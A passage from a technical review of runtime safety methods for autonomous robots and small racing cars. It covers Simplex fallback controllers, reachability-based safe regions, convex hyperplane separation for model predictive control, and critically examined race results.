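Other researchers kept a fixed fallback controller and studied which situations it could handle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a Husky, a four-wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The fallback was a simple path tracker limited to 0.5 metres per second. They simulated it from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each, and identified a region of states from which it always returned the robot to the path. A learned controller could drive as long as the robot stayed inside this region.

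In simulation, a deliberately undertrained controller strayed up to 2.75 metres from a square path on its own and up to 0.94 metres with the fallback. The deviation with the fallback was within the limit but exceeded the maximum of 0.68 metres predicted by earlier simulations. The square path had sharper turns than the random paths used in those simulations, and their results could not guarantee safety in situations they did not include.

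Using the fallback could also slow the car. After each handover, the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in the simulations. On the square path, a fully trained controller averaged 0.73 metres per second alone and 0.49 with the fallback, the same as the fallback by itself. On a gently curving path, the controller lost almost no speed when the fallback was added.

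The next version replaced the simulations with a proof. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, cite Musau's first race car study as an example of run-time reachability and object to the computing time that such methods need on small machines. They moved the expensive part to the design stage:

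1. Find a small region around the path in which the fallback provably reduces any error.
2. Divide the possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell and each narrow range of path curvature, compute the reachable set under the fallback. Keep the cell if the robot stays within 1 metre of the path and ends up in the small region.
3. At run time, look up the curvatures of the path ahead and keep only the cells that are safe for all of them.
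4. Predict where the learned controller's command will take the robot. If that state lies in a remaining cell, the command passes.

On a gentle bend, the robot can use every cell that is safe for gentle bends, even cells from which it could not recover on a hairpin. The design also allows several fallbacks, and a command passes if any of them could recover. The team used a slower fallback that could recover from more states and a faster one that usually returned to the path sooner.

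The proof took about 100 minutes of computation for each of the 24 fallback settings the team tried, but a run-time decision then took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Musau's check averaged between 5 and 11 milliseconds, though on a weaker computer.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 0.98 metres of the path, even when the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. With the same prediction time, the real robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres, because the equations leave out wheel slip, delays and limits on acceleration. With a prediction time of 0.5 seconds, it still exceeded the 1-metre limit three times when both fallbacks were available. Only 0.75 seconds kept it within the limit in every test. Jäger and colleagues found these values by trial, so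 the safety of the real robot depends on experiments as well as the proof.

They finally let a neural network drive the robot along a city route, with predictions reaching 0.6 seconds ahead. Excluding the start and end of the route, a fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. This learned controller did a far larger share of the driving than the ones on Musau's real car, but its task was easier, since safety here meant staying close to a given path. The proof does not cover an opponent that blocks the path.

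## Planning inside a computed safe region, 2022 to 2023

In a later chapter of his dissertation, Musau tried a different way to handle opponents. A program works out where the opponents could be in the near future, marks out a region that avoids them and the walls, and plans the car's path inside that region. This design has no learned controller, fallback or switching rule. Bogomolov, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, including Musau, published a revised version in *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023).

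The planning uses model predictive control. The controller predicts a short stretch of driving, searches for the steering and throttle commands that give the best result within the constraints, carries out the first pair and starts again from the car's new position. In Musau's version, a good result means getting close to a target point with plenty of throttle and no abrupt changes in either command.

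One cycle goes like this:

1. The laser scanner measures the distances to walls and obstacles, and a program thins out the readings.
2. A simple driving program, the local planner, picks the target point.
3. The box computation from the earlier studies gives the area each opponent will cover if it keeps its current velocity. In the published example, it looks half a second ahead.
4. Another program finds straight lines that fence off a safe region around the car and the target.
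5. The model predictive controller plans a path inside the region.

The team tested the design only in simulation, and the simulator supplied the exact position and speed of every car. The constant-velocity assumption is riskier here than in the earlier studies because the opponents averaged up to 5.3 metres per second.

### Why free space is hard to plan in

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A rectangle is convex, but the free space on a race track usually isn't. On a bend, a straight line between two points on the track can cut through the inside wall. If an opponent is in the middle of the track, a straight line from the free space on its left to the free space on its right can pass through the opponent.

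Many optimisation programs improve a path through small changes, so they can miss the best one. Suppose the fastest way past an opponent is on the right, but the program starts with a path on the left. Shifting the path slightly to the right only brings it closer to the opponent, so the program returns the best path on the left. To find the best path overall, it would have to try both sides of each opponent, and with five opponents there are up to 32 combinations.

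A convex region contains no obstacles for the car to get stuck behind. If the cost function is also convex and the car's equations are linear, any path that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. The region in Musau's design is convex, but he kept the nonlinear steering equations because they describe the car more accurately, and he acknowledges that the resulting problem is generally not convex.

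### Fencing off the obstacles

A hyperplane is a flat boundary that divides a space in two. In two dimensions it is a straight line, written as $a^T x = b$. It separates two sets of points if they lie on opposite sides.

One line is rarely enough on a track, which has walls on both sides. Bogomolov and colleagues therefore compute several lines together. Each obstacle point must lie beyond at least one line, while the car and the target must lie on the safe side of all of them. If $Q$ is the set of obstacle points, $c$ the car, $l$ the target and $a_i^T x \le b_i$ the safe side of line $i$, the condition is

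$$\text{for every } q \in Q \text{ there is an } i \text{ with } a_i^T q \ge b_i, \qquad a_i^T c \le b_i \ \text{ and } \ a_i^T l \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The set $Q$ contains laser readings and points from the opponents' reachable sets that lie within a chosen distance of the car. The safe region is the overlap of all the safe sides and is always convex.

For example, suppose a car, treated as a single point, is at (0, 0), with a target at (4, 0) and obstacle points at (2, 1) and (3, −0.8), all in metres. The obstacle points are on opposite sides of the car's path, so no single line can cut off both. The line $y = 1$ cuts off the first and $y = -0.8$ cuts off the second, which leaves a strip 1.8 metres wide. The largest circle that fits in this strip has a radius of 0.9 metres.

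Other pairs of lines leave more room. If both lines pass through the same obstacle points but rise 0.4 metres for every metre forward, the car and the target are still inside, and the radius grows to 1.02 metres. The program therefore has to choose among many valid regions.

Sometimes no valid region exists. A convex region that contains the car and the target also contains the straight line between them, so if an opponent's reachable set lies across that line, the condition is impossible to meet, even with plenty of room on both sides. This could easily happen when the local planner puts the target on the centre line and an opponent is driving there. Neither version of the published algorithm includes a step for this case.

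The condition also treats each obstacle point separately. If the two points in the example were the ends of one flat obstacle, the strip would still satisfy the condition even though the obstacle blocked it. Laser readings from the middle of the obstacle would rule out the strip, but the program thins the readings with the Ramer-Douglas-Peucker algorithm, which tends to drop points along straight edges. Bogomolov and colleagues do not discuss this risk.

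### Three ways to draw the lines

The team's first method, constrained optimisation, starts with a fixed number of lines and adjusts their positions and angles. Each obstacle point adds one constraint. At each step, the program replaces the constraints and the objective with linear approximations and uses these to find a better set of lines.

The program can have the objective of keeping the lines close to the obstacles, or it can accept any lines that satisfy the condition. In Musau's tests with two lines, the first option gave a region more than four times as large as the second.

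The second method, bi-level optimisation, nests one problem inside another. The outer problem looks for the smallest number of lines that separate the obstacles from the car and target. The inner problem finds the largest circle that fits between the lines. For a circle with centre $p$ and radius $r$, it maximises $r$ subject to

$$a_i^T p + \lVert a_i \rVert\, r \le b_i \quad \text{for every line } i,$$

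which keeps the whole circle on the safe side of each line. Bogomolov and colleagues use the circle as a measure of size because it is faster to optimise than the area of an irregular region.

(The published formula for the outer problem requires every obstacle point to lie beyond every line. That is impossible in the example above, so the program presumably uses the "at least one line" condition instead.)

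They compared both methods with a simpler one from model predictive contouring control (MPCC), which Liniger, Domahidi and Morari developed for much smaller cars (*Optimization-Based Autonomous Racing of 1:43 Scale RC Cars*, 2017). For each step of the predicted path, the program takes the nearest point on the centre line, projects it onto the left and right borders of the track and draws a line along each border there. The car has to stay between the two lines at that step. The method takes very little time because it involves no optimisation.

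The border lines alone do not account for opponents, so Liniger and colleagues added a search over a grid of positions and times. The search finds a short path around the opponents, which determines the side on which to pass each one. The program then narrows the corridor to match. They demonstrated this on real cars with stationary obstacles. Bogomolov and colleagues do not say whether their MPCC comparison includes the search.

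The next table shows the average computing time for each method and the average radius of the largest circle that fits between the lines and has its centre between the car and the target. Porto and Walker are simulated tracks, with no other cars in these tests.

| Situation | MPCC corridor | Constrained | Bi-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | 0.06 ms, radius 1.29 | 132 ms, radius 1.30 | 19 ms, radius 1.07 |
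| Walker | 0.08 ms, radius 0.70 | 120 ms, radius 0.68 | 19 ms, radius 0.72 |
| Overtaking one opponent | 0.09 ms, radius 0.63 | 180 ms, radius 0.66 | 22 ms, radius 0.76 |
| Overtaking two opponents | 0.10 ms, radius 0.47 | 265 ms, radius 0.49 | 26 ms, radius 0.47 |

The extra computation added little space. Constrained optimisation increased the radius by about 5% when overtaking and reduced it by 4% on the empty Walker track. The bi-level method gained 20% with one opponent but only 2% with two, and it lost 17% on Porto. It also sometimes produced more than two lines, which makes the planning problem harder for the model predictive controller.

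In their first race car study, Musau and colleagues made a new control decision every 50 milliseconds. The bi-level method would fit into that period and leave about half of it for path planning. Constrained optimisation takes between two and five periods before planning can begin. In 265 milliseconds, just over five periods, a car travelling at 3 metres per second covers about 80 centimetres. The races nevertheless used constrained optimisation, and Bogomolov and colleagues report no races with the bi-level method.

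### The races

The published races took place on the Porto track, with two or three cars and no other obstacles. The team ran each setting 30 times for up to 60 seconds. They scored safety as the percentage of runs without a collision.

The local planner was either the path tracker or the gap follower from the earlier study with opponents. They also let each program drive the car by itself. The table gives the safety score and the car's average speed.

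| Controller | Local planner | Two cars | Three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracker alone | – | 100%, 4.7 m/s | 70%, 4.7 m/s |
| Gap follower alone | – | 38%, 5.3 m/s | 28%, 5.4 m/s |
| MPCC corridor | Path tracker | 47%, 3.0 m/s | 17%, 1.8 m/s |
| New method | Path tracker | 13%, 3.1 m/s | 30%, 2.8 m/s |
| MPCC corridor | Gap follower | 20%, 3.0 m/s | 3%, 1.7 m/s |
| New method | Gap follower | 0%, 0.0 m/s | 0%, 1.2 m/s |

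(The gap follower's exact scores, 38.33% and 28.33%, are impossible with 30 runs. They would fit 23 and 17 safe runs out of 60.)

Bogomolov and colleagues conclude that their system can "increase autonomous vehicle safety without loss of efficiency" compared with MPCC, especially with more opponents. By efficiency they mean average speed. The table supports this claim in only one of its four comparisons, the three-car races with the path tracker as local planner. The new method had nine safe runs there and MPCC had five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the two-car races with the same planner, the new method had four safe runs and MPCC had 14, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

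The path tracker did better alone than as part of either system, although it does nothing to avoid other cars. It had a perfect score with two cars, probably because the opponent steered around it or the two cars seldom came close. Since a driver could do well on this track without being able to avoid opponents, the low scores of the two planning systems may have more to do with how they drove than with how they chose a safe region. Bogomolov and colleagues write that their controller needs a better cost function to choose suitable speeds in corners.

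The safety score also counts a collision against the car when an opponent hits it from behind. This probably happened often. With two cars and the path tracker as planner, the car using the new method averaged 3.1 metres per second and its opponent 5.2. With the gap follower as planner, the car averaged 0.00 metres per second, so it most likely stood still until the opponent ran into it. But the MPCC car was just as slow in the two-car races with the path tracker, so rear-end collisions alone do not explain why the new method did worse there. Bogomolov and colleagues suggest that a future score take blame into account.

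The dissertation includes the same Porto results, as well as races on two tracks that the 2023 paper leaves out, Walker and Barca. On those two tracks, the new method avoided a collision in one of 240 runs, and MPCC did so in 26. The path tracker alone scored 100% on Walker with two cars and 88% with three, but 0% on Barca, where no controller scored above 3%. Across all three tracks, the new method beat MPCC in one of twelve settings, tied with it at 0% in three and lost in eight.

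Musau also tested the controllers on Porto with other obstacles:

| Controller | Local planner | Static obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracker alone | – | 2% | 2% |
| Gap follower alone | – | 0% | 13% |
| MPCC corridor | Path tracker | 0% | 0% |
| MPCC corridor | Gap follower | 7% | 0% |
| New method | Either | 0% | 0% |

The new method had a collision in every run. Almost everything else tested also failed, so the tests are little help in judging which method is better. They also don't support the idea that the computed region kept the car safe.

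### Staying safe after the planned stretch

Like the earlier check, this design looks only a short way ahead, so a plan can be safe over that stretch and still end in an inevitable collision state. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, note that the plan that makes the most progress often ends in such a state.

Their remedy is the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the car can stay on the track forever. To compute it, a program starts with every state in which the car is on the track and deletes those from which every possible command leads out of the set. It repeats this until no such states remain. If the model is accurate, a planner that keeps the car inside the kernel always has another safe plan.

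Musau mentions viability kernels as a possible way to give his Simplex design the guarantee it lacks. But they have to be computed in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Liniger and Lygeros's version also handles only stationary obstacles.

*Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) describes a related approach for simulated races among random obstacles. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a backward method, to find dangerous states for a simplified car, then penalises paths through those states when it plans for a more detailed model. With the detailed model, the full method had no collisions and one failed run, which timed out.

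For moving opponents, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reverse part of Musau's procedure in *Robust Spatiotemporal Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Autonomous Racing via Topological Gap Identification*. Their program predicts where each opponent will be when the car reaches it and looks for a gap that stays wide enough throughout the manoeuvre. It then chooses a target inside that gap, so an opponent is much less likely to lie between the car and the target. In four overtaking scenarios in the F1/10 simulator, between 81% and 94% of attempts succeeded without a collision. The model predictive controller took 19 milliseconds on average and 67 at most.

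Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the car is safe. They predict the opponents' movements statistically and normally widen the space around each opponent to allow for errors, but they drop that allowance when an opponent is crossing the track. If the calculation fails numerically because the constraints are too tight, the controller issues the command it would have chosen without constraints.
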